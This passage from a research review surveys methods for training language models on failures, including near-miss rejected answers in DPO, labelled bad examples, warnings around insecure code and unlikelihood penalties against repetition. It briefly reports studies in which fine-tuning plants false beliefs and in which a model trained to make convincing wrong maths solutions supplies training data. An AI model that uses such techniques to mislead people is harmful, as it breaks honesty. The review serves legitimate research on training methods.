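Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the model must already have had the knowledge. They think the wrong answers help it tell facts from plausible falsehoods. The result with unrelated text suggests that something simpler also contributes. Models give some answers a high probability just because they are common phrases, and comparing two models may cancel that advantage. The wrong options in a test may also have a recognisable style.

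It is unclear how much of this carries over to a model that writes its own answers. Hamdan and Yuret say the two-model structure makes generation difficult, and suggest using it to evaluate answers instead. One problem is that the ratio can be high for nonsense. If a meaningless string has probability 10⁻²⁰ under the first model and 10⁻²³ under the second, its ratio is 1,000, far above table salt's ratio of 2. Such strings are never among the options in a multiple-choice test, but a search over all possible text could find them.

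### Making plausible mistakes on purpose

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* tests near-misses in written solutions to maths problems. The researchers first trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make convincing mistakes. They used GRPO but reversed the usual reward, so the model got the highest reward when its final answer was wrong but a reward model and a second judge rated its reasoning highly. An answer in the wrong format got −1, which stopped the model from getting easy rewards by leaving out the final answer.

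They then used these mistakes as the rejected answers in DPO. The chosen answers were correct solutions by the model they wanted to improve, which had already had reinforcement learning. For comparison, they ran DPO with ordinary wrong answers, collected by sampling and checking. The table shows average scores on seven tests:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
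| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO with plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

(These averages come from the seven published scores. The paper's own averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

Training on plausible mistakes worked better than training on ordinary ones for all three models, but it beat reinforcement learning by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper's abstract gives a 2.03% improvement over models trained with reinforcement learning, but that number matches the gap to a different baseline, which added supervised fine-tuning on wrong solutions after reinforcement learning. On the 7B model, training on plausible mistakes raised four of the seven scores and lowered the other three.

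According to an automated annotator, the ordinary wrong answers mostly contained faulty logic, while the plausible ones more often relied on a false fact or the wrong theorem. The reward model rated the plausible mistakes almost as highly as correct solutions, but this is weak evidence of their quality because the model that generated them had been trained to score highly on that same reward model.

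An ablation gives better evidence that plausibility helped. The researchers ran DPO on the 7B model without earlier reinforcement learning, and its average on five maths tests rose from 33.3 to 34.5. When they left the reward model's score out of the reward for making mistakes, training on the resulting mistakes instead lowered the average from 33.3 to 32.3.

### Near-misses in grid puzzles

Written solutions can go wrong in many places, so it is hard to control how close a wrong solution is to the right one. Grid puzzles make this easier. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) took models already trained on such puzzles with SFT and used DPO to train them to prefer the right grid to a near-miss.

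The researchers made some near-misses by altering the correct grid directly, for example by shifting its contents, thinning its shapes or changing 5% of its cells. For others, they took a program that solves a puzzle, reversed part of its rule or asked GPT-5.4 to rewrite the rule as something close to its opposite, and then ran the changed program.

Across three models and six sets of puzzles, accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points. That figure is somewhat too optimistic because it uses the best kind of near-miss for each model and puzzle set. Each of the four ways of altering the grid directly raised accuracy by an average of 1.7 to 2.0 points. Much of the gain also came from the smallest set, where one puzzle is worth about 2.2 points. Without that set, the 2.5-point average falls to 1.7.

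Not every near-miss helped. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, three of the four ways of altering the grid lowered one model's accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Training on rewritten rules from 200 tasks also left one model slightly worse than SFT did. Yang and colleagues think this happened because GPT-5.4 kept producing the same few kinds of mistake, and the model learned too much from those patterns.

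DPO improved both steps of the full system, which writes many candidate grids and then chooses among them. On average, the system solved 4.6 more puzzles per set, 2.2 from writing new correct candidates and 2.4 from choosing better among candidates it already had. On ARC-AGI-1, models that answered directly improved by at most 0.25 points. Near-misses may therefore help a model recognise right answers more than they help it write them, although nearly half the full system's gain came from new correct candidates.

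The main comparison adds DPO to a model that has had SFT. It doesn't include more SFT on the right grids or DPO with obviously wrong grids, so it shows that this training helps, but not that it helps because the rejected grids are close to the right ones.

### Choosing the rejected answers during training

A developer who has several wrong answers to each prompt can also choose among them as training proceeds. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, base this choice on a different interpretation of DPO, in which the model should make the preferred answer likely compared with every other possible answer. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the rejected answer serves as a sample from them. The answers that the current policy favours contribute most to the sum, so they make the most useful samples.

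Their method, MC-PO, picks a rejected answer with a probability proportional to

(p / p_ref)^β

MC-PO favours answers whose probability has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-probabilities of three wrong answers have changed by 0, −5 and −20. MC-PO would pick them 57%, 35% and 8% of the time. If training starts from the reference model, all three are equally likely to be picked at first, and later picks depend on the model's current weaknesses.

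On Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, MC-PO won 35.8% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with GPT-4, while DPO with randomly chosen rejected answers won 33.7%. On Arena-Hard, a second set of instructions, MC-PO scored 63.8% and DPO 60.3%. Always choosing the answer with the lowest weight gave worse and less stable results. MC-PO's advantage was smaller when a model had written all the candidates itself. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the candidates being too similar.

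Removing the better wrong answers from the pool reduced the benefit of MC-PO. This seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, in which the worst rejected answers gave the highest score on AlpacaEval 2. However, the two studies used different data and selection methods. MC-PO's selection depends on which answers the model currently favours, and that may matter more than how the answers rank in quality.

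### Learning from two weak answers

If the useful information is in the difference between two answers, the better one may not need to be good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from a pair even when neither answer is better than what it could write itself.

They tested this on UltraFeedback after removing answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Two Llama models then trained on the remaining pairs, either with SFT on the chosen answers or with DPO on both. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

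| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Both kinds of training used the same chosen answers. Imitating those answers made the models worse, while contrasting them with even weaker answers made the models slightly better. DPO also measures changes against a reference model, which could account for some of the difference. But the direction of the comparison mattered in another experiment, where the 8B model's average rose to 64.3 when the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model, and fell to 63.2 when they swapped the labels.

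A toy experiment shows that learning from preference pairs can be both powerful and risky. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. The model learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were enough.

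Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a mathematical model in which a student learns from two imperfect teachers. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Even when both teachers point in a poor direction, the difference between them points partly towards the truth. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student once the problem has more than 2,000 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the teachers' mistakes rarely align with the student's. Training must also stop before the teachers' mistakes accumulate.

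In a larger test, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the standard preference dataset for this model, which was built using much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0.

The researchers also compared 21 pairings of Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers widened, until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. So the most useful rejected answers here were clearly worse than the chosen ones. This is consistent with the findings about near-misses, because an answer can be much worse overall and still contain a mistake the model is likely to make.

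### When a near-miss damages the right answer

Near-misses are informative because they share so much with right answers, but that similarity also makes them risky to penalize. Razin and colleagues found that chosen answers lose the most probability when the model represents them much like the rejected ones. Likra avoids this risk by training a separate model on the wrong answers. Its results therefore suggest how much information near-misses contain, but not how much a model can learn from being penalized for them.

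Chen and colleagues provide the clearest warning. They made rejected answers by swapping two tokens in each chosen answer. DPO on these pairs badly damaged the model, which won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.2% on Arena-Hard. When the altered answers were one of several options, MC-PO did better than random selection, but its AlpacaEval 2 score still dropped from 35.8% to 29.0%.

Geng and colleagues saw a milder form of this. Pairing answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made the trained model worse, and both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. The researchers suspect that even the rejected answers were much better than the model's own, so penalising them suppressed good behaviour.

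Yet some of the altered grids in DiARC were also very close to the right ones, and training on them usually helped. One likely reason is that a single wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong. Swapping two tokens in a chatbot's answer may leave it nearly as good. If so, most of the text that DPO penalises is good.

The position of the mistake should also matter. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and Ren argued that these effects cancel only up to the point where the answers diverge. If the answers differ only in the final number, DPO affects little else. If they diverge near the beginning, DPO also penalises any correct steps that come later in the rejected answer. Those steps have almost the same context in both answers, so the penalty can easily make them less likely in the right answer too. Setlur and colleagues' per-step method avoids this.

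This can't fully explain DiARC's results, because correct cells often follow a wrong one in its grids. Its training also used a low learning rate and updated only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited the damage.

Plausible maths mistakes may be safer for another reason. A separate model wrote them, so they could be as convincing as a correct solution but use different wording and steps. Razin and colleagues measure similarity by how the trained model represents two answers, not by how convincing a judge finds them, so a developer may be able to find mistakes that are convincing but not too similar. To test that, researchers would need to vary the similarity while keeping the chosen answers fixed, and measure both accuracy and the chosen answers' probability. Razin and colleagues did something close to this for refusals, but the evidence for reasoning comes from separate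 experiments with different models and data.

### When the failure was right

Near-misses are also harder to label correctly. If two answers are almost equally good, a judge is more likely to reject the better one. For this reason, Chen and colleagues left the second-best answer out of each set.

Suppose a share e of the pairs has the labels reversed, but the pairs are otherwise similar. Early in DPO, when every pair has nearly the same weight, each reversed pair cancels a correct one. The remaining push is

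1 − 2e

of what perfect labels would give. Geng and colleagues labelled the larger model's answer as better without checking, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of those labels. If GPT-4o was always right, 61% of the push remained. Replacing the labels with GPT-4o's made little difference, with an average score of 62.9 compared with 63.4. Training could tolerate these errors because one model was clearly better on average. If 40% of the labels were wrong, as might happen with very close pairs, only 20% of the push would remain.

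Selecting the failures a model is most likely to produce can increase the share of right answers mislabelled as wrong. Suppose 10% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and a method is three times as likely to select each of these as it is to select a real mistake, because the model is more likely to produce them. A quarter of the selected failures would then be right answers.

Training a model to make plausible mistakes carries the same risk. The model earns the most reward for good reasoning that the checker marks wrong, which includes correct solutions whose final answer the checker fails to recognise. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* reports another ablation that dropped the requirement that the final answer be wrong, which allowed correct solutions into the rejected set. After DPO, the model averaged 27.0 on the five maths tests, down from 33.3 before training.

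## Can a model learn from failures that are shown to it with a label?

A developer can train a model on wrong answers with ordinary SFT, rather than penalising them, by putting a label such as "bad" before each one. The developer puts "good" before good answers, and also in the prompt when people use the model.

Suppose the training data contain Alice's four answers in proportion to their original probabilities, each after a label with its verdict. A model that fits these data perfectly gives these probabilities:

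| Answer | After "good" | After "bad" | Model picks the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 = 5, and 5 − 1 = 4. She has 4. | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| She gains 2 and loses 1, so she has 4. | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 + 2 = 5. She has 5. | 0 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. She has 6. | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

In the last column, the model has to write the label itself. It starts with "bad" half the time, and "She has 5" becomes its most likely answer. The method therefore works only if something sets the label to "good".

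The "good" column is also the target of SFT on the two good answers alone, so with a perfect fit, the labelled failures add nothing. Any benefit must come from the parameters the model uses for both labels. Training on bad answers may teach it arithmetic or phrasing that it also needs for good ones, and the contrast may help it learn what makes an answer good. But the shared parameters can also carry errors from the bad answers into the good ones.

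### Labels during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used such labels from the start of pretraining, a method known as conditional training. They trained small models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text or code. Separate experiments covered three kinds of unwanted content: offensive language, personal details such as email addresses, and Python code that broke style rules. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line, and they put a good or bad marker in front of it based on its score.

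To generate text, they prompted the model with the good marker. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that they set the probability of the bad marker to zero, so the model couldn't switch to bad text partway through. The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with standard pretraining.

Korbak and colleagues also tried filtering, which discarded the worst documents and repeated the rest until the model had seen the same amount of text. Filtering reduced unwanted content about as well, and it did best on code style. But on two of the three tasks, it reduced general ability the most. The researchers estimated general ability from how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3 or a related code model. Conditional training reduced general ability less on those tasks, and it slightly beat standard pretraining at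 predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering did better at writing working programs. Unlikelihood, the penalty loss in the comparison, greatly reduced offensive text but had little effect on the other two problems.

So the discarded text probably contained something useful. But filtering kept or removed whole documents, so it discarded some good sentences along with the bad and left bad sentences in the documents it kept. Conditional training marked single sentences or lines, and this finer labelling could explain part of its advantage.

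The labels worked better when they were present from the start of pretraining. For personal details, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half. Korbak and colleagues then had another model search for prompts that drew out the unwanted content. Over ten rounds of this search, the scores of all the models kept rising with no clear plateau. Prompting the models with the good label made bad text rare, but they could still produce it.

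### A bad answer next to a good one

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts a poor answer and a better one into the same training text. The question comes first, then "Bad:" with the poor answer, then "Good:" with the better one. Other templates use full sentences as labels or put the better answer first. The model learns to write an answer that fits its label, with the other answer in its context for comparison. When the trained model is used, the only label in the prompt is the positive one.

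The two answers are often so similar that the model could copy most of the first one. To discourage this, the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random. The paper is unclear about whether the model also learns to write the first answer. One passage says that the model is trained to predict every token of every answer, while another says that the loss covers only the last answer. If the loss covers only the last answer, a bad answer that comes first is only context, and training never directly makes it more likely.

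Human judges compared summaries of Reddit posts on accuracy, coherence and coverage. On average, they preferred Chain of Hindsight in 44% of comparisons and SFT on good answers in 28%, and the rest were ties. Against SFT with one labelled answer at a time, the figures were 42% and 30%, and against RLHF they were 45% and 31%. In a separate test, the models had to identify the better of two dialogues. Chain of Hindsight did better than SFT with one labelled answer at a time, which did better than SFT on good answers alone.

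These results favour labelled failures over successes alone, at least by the standards of 2023. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT on the smallest models, but Liu and colleagues found that its advantage grew with model size, perhaps because a model has to understand the labels before it can use them.

Labels can also cover a whole series of actions. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied agents, models that use tools such as search engines to complete a task. Developers usually fine-tune agents only on successful attempts, which are expensive to collect because even strong models often fail. The researchers also trained on failed attempts, using a prefix to mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and found that the failures helped when there was little training data. But one prefix for a whole attempt doesn't identify which action went wrong, so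 the model also learns to associate any good actions in a failed attempt with the failure label.

### When the warning becomes part of the answer

A warning is also a kind of label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" around it. Other copies of the model trained on the same kind of code without warnings, on descriptions of the vulnerabilities, or on passing references to them in fiction and news. Clean code made up the rest of each dataset. The models then had to write new code for tasks such as database queries, where security mistakes are common:

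| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Extra clean code | 10.0% |
| Passing references to vulnerabilities | 23.3% |
| Descriptions without code | 33.3% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% |

Training on the warnings barely reduced how often the model wrote vulnerable code. The model also included the warning format in every output, even those without vulnerable code.

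The paper's title and abstract claim that warnings teach models what they warn against. The experiment supports this for one small model, but its numbers are imprecise. All six rates are multiples of one in thirty, so each may come from only 30 outputs. If so, the two highest rates correspond to 23 and 25 outputs, and the true difference could be anywhere from a reduction of about 27 points to an increase of about 14. The study therefore can't show that warnings have no effect, but the rise from 16.7% without fine-tuning to 76.7% is far too large to be chance.

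This result doesn't contradict conditional training. Korbak and colleagues started each output with the good marker and blocked the bad one. Enkhbayar's prompts had no label for good code, and the model could write the warning itself. It had learned to follow a warning with insecure code, much as the model in the last column of the table for Alice's problem can write "bad" and then a wrong answer. To test whether the label itself fails, a researcher would need to mark the clean code as good, start each answer with that mark and prevent the model from writing the warning.

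Enkhbayar tried 15 system prompts to correct the behaviour. It made no difference to ask for secure code, tell the model to act as a security expert or have it reason about security first. One prompt warning that the model's training might be compromised reduced the rate to zero, although the paper's introduction says that prompting failed uniformly. Telling the model that security didn't matter raised the rate from 7% to 20%. The paper doesn't explain why this test started at 7% when the main experiment found 76.7%. If the other prompts also started that low, they had little room to lower the rate.

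Two other remedies changed the model's internal activity. Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features, to find four features that were active when the model wrote vulnerable code. Setting them to zero while the model generated code left the rate at 88%. Fine-tuning with the features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. Showing that blocking the features caused this drop would require a comparison with the same fine-tuning without the block.

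Enkhbayar's explanation is that the model represents warning about insecure code and writing it in almost the same way. One feature was about as active in vulnerable code with warnings as in vulnerable code without them, and much less active in safe code. But the first two groups should share features even in a model that understands the warning, because both contain vulnerable code. The analysis also used a different model, Gemma-2-2B.

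*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests a related idea with false facts. Fine-tuning on documents with clear signs that they were false could still make a model believe their claims. The signs weakened the effect, but only for egregious falsehoods. The models easily recognised the documents as false when asked directly, so a model that recognises a label can still learn the claims it marks as false. Instructing the model to pretend that the content was true could prevent the false belief, though only in chat mode.

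Penalizing an output doesn't always stop a model from learning its content either. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) showed a small model passwords only in examples that trained it not to write them. In one specially designed setup, the model still guessed the passwords 13% more often than by chance.

### Wrong reasoning as a good example

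*Learning from Mistakes* reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning on maths problems and on questions from MMLU. They sorted these solutions by whether the final answer matched the known one, then trained other models to imitate only the right solutions or only the wrong ones. The wrong solutions had no label at all. The table shows the results of training on the maths solutions, averaged over four maths tests and three tests of general reasoning:

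| Model | Maths, right solutions | Maths, wrong solutions | General, right solutions | General, wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Imitating wrong solutions gave mixed results on maths but raised general reasoning scores by 10 to 15 points compared with imitating right ones. Training on the full mixture of both did about as well on general reasoning as training on the wrong ones alone.

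The effect was much smaller in the other direction. Training on wrong MMLU solutions gave maths scores an average of 2 points higher than training on right ones, and the two largest models gained nothing from the wrong solutions. On general reasoning, the area the training questions came from, all four Qwen models did better when trained on right solutions.

The paper's explanation is that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many good steps, like the addition in "3 + 2 = 5. She has 5." Wrong solutions are also more varied. Training on them reduced the loss more slowly, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less overfitting to a narrow style of solution. After training, the models' reasoning had about 36% higher entropy and used words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often.

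The paper's error counts suggest another explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the wrong solutions by type of error and put 2,599 of the 3,660 maths solutions, or 71%, in a category called "Evaluation System". Only 195 had logical errors and 27 had calculation errors. If the category means what its name suggests, many of the solutions in it may have failed because of how the check compared answers, and their reasoning may have been sound. The maths experiment would then be weaker evidence about learning from mistakes than the paper's title implies. For MMLU, where the advantage was small, the same category covered 23% of the wrong solutions, and logical errors made up almost half.

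The researchers also propose a way to use all the solutions without sorting them. Their method, GLOW, gives each solution a weight of

α · (1 − σ(β · Δ))

where Δ is how far the loss on that solution fell since the previous pass through the data, and α and β are settings. A solution the model is still struggling to predict gets more weight, and early in training this tends to favour the wrong ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, GLOW raised the general reasoning average from 65.6 to 67.3 and the maths average from 52.7 to 55.2, compared with ordinary SFT on the same mixture.

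The main difference from the warning experiment is probably how much of each example is harmful to imitate. In a wrong maths solution, the harmful part may be a single step, and the model can learn a lot from the rest. In the code experiment, the model is supposed to avoid the insecure code itself, so imitating it well does harm. The same is true of a leaked password, because no part of it is worth imitating.

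The two studies also measured different things. Enkhbayar counted how often the unwanted content came back, while *Learning from Mistakes* measured accuracy, mostly on subjects other than maths. A model could score higher on general reasoning and still repeat some of the mistakes it had imitated in maths. The lower maths score of the 14-billion-parameter model would fit this, but accuracy alone can't show whether the model repeated those mistakes.

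### Errors in the prompt

A developer can avoid training the model to write failures by putting them in the prompt and training only on the text that follows. Without such training, errors in the prompt make models much less accurate. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models problems and a wrong answer, presented either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 38% of their accuracy on spatial maths problems and 40% on coding.

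Models often copied the error they had seen. In a test of seven smaller models on multiple-choice science questions, the prompt repeated the same wrong option ten times without labelling it as wrong. That option then made up at least 75% of each model's wrong answers, although the researchers had picked it at random from the three wrong ones.

The researchers then put random wrong answers into the prompts during PPO and DPO training. PPO rewarded the model for answering correctly despite the error in the prompt. They trained one set of models on science questions and another on questions about what people think and feel, then tested each set on its training subject and two related benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy when the prompt contains three earlier mistakes by the model:

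| Model | Logical, plain PPO | Logical, PPO with errors | Social, plain PPO | Social, PPO with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.5 | 42.8 | 46.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 58.4 | 47.3 | 65.2 |

Training with errors raised accuracy by a relative average of 43% over plain PPO and 34% over plain DPO, but the gains varied widely. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing on logical reasoning but a great deal on social reasoning. When the mistake came from the user, the average gains were 60% for PPO and 35% for DPO.

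This training teaches a model to recover from an error already in the conversation. If "She has 5" is there, Alice's model should now be more likely to work out the answer for itself. That doesn't make it less likely to write "She has 5" when it starts from scratch. Nam and colleagues make a similar distinction, because their gains did not reliably carry over to conversations where the model had to correct its own mistakes over several attempts. In such conversations, the model may be unable to solve the problem at all, and each failed attempt adds another bad example to its context.

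*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) also puts errors in the prompt, but aims to improve the model's general accuracy at maths. A small student model answers each training problem five times. If at least 60% of the answers are wrong and at least 80% of the wrong answers agree with each other, the method calls the problem a stubborn failure. If at least 60% are wrong but fewer than 80% of those agree, the failure is inconsistent. If fewer than 60% are wrong, it is sporadic.

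For example, five answers of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 to Alice's problem would be a stubborn failure, and the student probably has one fixed misconception. Answers of 5, 6, 3, 4 and 4 would be an inconsistent failure, which suggests that the student has no reliable method.

A stronger teacher model then writes five corrections suited to the type of failure. It tries several approaches to a persistent mistake, provides a complete method for an inconsistent failure, and makes a small repair to a sporadic one. From the correct results, the researchers keep the one whose first eight sentences after the mistake have the highest average log-probability under the student, because the student is most likely to be able to reproduce it.

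In 90% of the final training examples, the student's wrong attempt is in the prompt, and the student learns to write a short diagnosis followed by a corrected solution. The other 10% go straight from the problem to the corrected solution, which is closer to practice in avoiding the mistake. The table compares this with training on the teacher's correct solutions to the same problems, written without seeing the student's mistakes. The scores are average accuracy on five sets of maths problems:

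| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's correct solutions | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Corrections of the student's mistakes, chosen at random | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Corrections the student can most easily reproduce | 79.0 | 80.0 |

The first two rows come closest to a direct test of whether the failures help. Including the student's mistakes and tailoring the corrections to them added 0.7 points for one student and 0.9 for the other. Choosing the most suitable correction added another 2.4 points for Llama and 1.0 for DeepSeek-Math. Each score appears to come from a single run. In a larger version of the experiment, the average varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs, so the benefit of the failures themselves is small and somewhat uncertain.

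The type of correction mattered much more. When the teacher used the same prompt for every failure and changed as little of the student's attempt as possible, Llama's average fell from 79.0 to 72.9. That is 3 points lower than with training on the teacher's correct solutions alone, even though the student still saw its own mistakes. Small corrections may not help much when the student's whole approach is wrong.

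## After training on a failure, does the model stop making it or make a different one?

Most of the results so far are accuracy scores. Few of the studies counted each kind of error before and after training, as Enkhbayar did for insecure code.

Penalizing a rejected output directly lowers its probability. It is harder to show that the model makes the same kind of mistake less often on new prompts, and harder still to show that no equally bad mistake has replaced it.

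### Repeated text

Repetition is the easiest error to count, because a program can find it without understanding the text. Welleck and colleagues trained a language model on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia, then gave it 50-word openings from test articles and had it write the next 100 words. Their main measure is the share of four-word sequences that duplicate others in the same continuation:

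1 − (different four-word sequences / all four-word sequences)

A 100-word continuation contains 97 four-word sequences. When the model always chose the most likely next word, about 43 of them were duplicates, compared with an average of less than one in human text.

The researchers applied the unlikelihood penalty in two ways. In the word-level version, the model trains on human text, and at each position the loss penalises every earlier word except the correct next word. In the sequence-level version, the model generates its own continuation and the loss penalises each word in a repeated sequence, so the model trains on its current failures. This sequence-level training took only 1,500 updates, about half of which used the penalty.

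| Training | Repeated sequences, most likely word | Repeated sequences, beam search | Next-word guesses that repeat a recent word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 62.7% | 25.6 |
| Word-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 57.7% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 60.9% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 55.9% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | | 48.7% | |

(Beam search keeps several partial continuations at once, ten in this case, and picks the most likely one at the end.)

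The test articles were new to the model, so the penalty made this kind of error rarer on new prompts. Text quality doesn't seem to have suffered. Perplexity hardly changed, and crowdworkers found text from the model with both penalties more natural than the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons. A developer can also reduce repetition without training, by sampling words at random or by blocking repeated sequences during generation. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with penalties to these alternatives in 59% and 60% of comparisons, margins too small to rule out chance. A small group of language researchers preferred it in 83% and 74%.

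The sequence-level penalty alone removed more than two thirds of the repeated sequences when the model chose the most likely word at each step, but it reduced a closely related error much less. The share of next-word guesses that repeated a recent word fell only from 62.7% to 60.9%. This second measure has the model guess each word of a human text, where it can't get caught in its own loops. Even with that difference in context, the model changed most in the behaviour that training had penalised.

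A mistake can also persist in a form that the measure doesn't detect. In one published example, the ordinary model writes that a basketball player "was named" to the same team on one date after another, and 27.7% of the sequences are repeats. After training with both penalties, the figure is 6.4%, but the text still goes from "On February 3, 2012, he was named" to "On March 7, 2012, he was named". The two honours are now different, but one is for professionals and the other is for college players, so the text makes no more sense than before. Welleck and colleagues didn't count false statements, so their results don't show whether these became more common.

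The loss does leave room for new errors. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) argues that the word-level penalty can make irrelevant words more likely, and the gradient that Welleck and colleagues derived shows when this happens. Let q be the probability of the penalised word and p that of a word that is neither penalised nor correct. With α = 1 and one penalised word, an update changes the irrelevant word's logit by

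p · (q / (1 − q) − 1)

times the learning rate. If p is 0.02, the change is −0.015 when q is 0.2 but +0.06 when q is 0.8. An irrelevant word therefore gets a boost whenever the penalised word has a probability above one half. The boost is small compared with that of the correct word, which would gain 1.06 if it also started at 0.02. The sequence-level penalty has no correct word to favour, because the model wrote the text itself. This may be one reason to alternate it with ordinary training.

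The new error can also be repetition. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO led to overlong answers with meaningless repetitions. The DPO run on a model that reads raw bytes instead reduced repetition but produced many more wrong answers in maths.

### Recognising the same mistake on a new prompt

There is no simple formula for most other mistakes. For questions with short answers, researchers can record the right answer along with the model's wrong one. Zhao and Yu (2026) did this in *The Value of Being Wrong* for models that answer questions about images. If a photo shows a song sparrow and the model calls it a fox sparrow, those two names form an error pair.

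The researchers collected error pairs on one set of labelled images and looked for them among the mistakes on another. When the model had to name a species, 94.2% of its wrong answers repeated a pair from the first set, and the 100 most common pairs covered 45.5% of them. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so much overlap, because the model's 4,881 mistakes on the labelled bird images could cover at most 12% of the 39,800 possible pairs among the 200 species. However, a model that often gives the same few names would also repeat many pairs.

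On open questions about images, by contrast, only 3.0% of wrong answers repeated an exact pair. One reason is that a model can make the same mistake in different words, such as "park", "public garden" and "green space". Zhao and Yu therefore compared meanings by turning each answer into a vector and measuring cosine similarity, which is higher for answers with similar meanings. Wrong answers were closer to the right answer than a randomly chosen answer was, by 0.144 on open questions and 0.117 on species. So the errors follow recognisable patterns even when the words differ. Some of the closeness may come from strict marking, though, since one of the paper's examples of an error is "circle" where the expected answer was "round".

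Zhao and Yu's method, SMILE, uses these past errors in the prompt and not in training, so the model's parameters never change. The model first answers a new question on its own. SMILE then finds past questions on which the model wrongly gave a similar answer, and adds them to the prompt with their correct answers and a note that they are easy to confuse. The prompt also contains correctly labelled examples with similar images. The table compares SMILE with a method that uses only similar images, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

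| Test | Similar images only | SMILE |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Flower species | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | 43.7 | 47.8 |
| Questions from blind users | 73.8 | 83.4 |

The gains were smallest for species, where errors repeat most exactly. Zhao and Yu say this is because similar images already provide most of the answer and accuracy is close to its maximum. The main comparison reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the particular confusions in the prompt became rarer.

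Researchers could use the same kind of record to evaluate training. They would list the error pairs in the training data and count how often the model produces them on new prompts before and after training. They would also count error pairs that were not in the training data, because a rise in those would suggest that the model had replaced some errors with others.

For factual errors, the closest result so far is that DPO beat SFT on TruthfulQA when both trained on the same chosen answers. TruthfulQA covers only common misconceptions, so this result doesn't show whether the model began making other factual errors more often.

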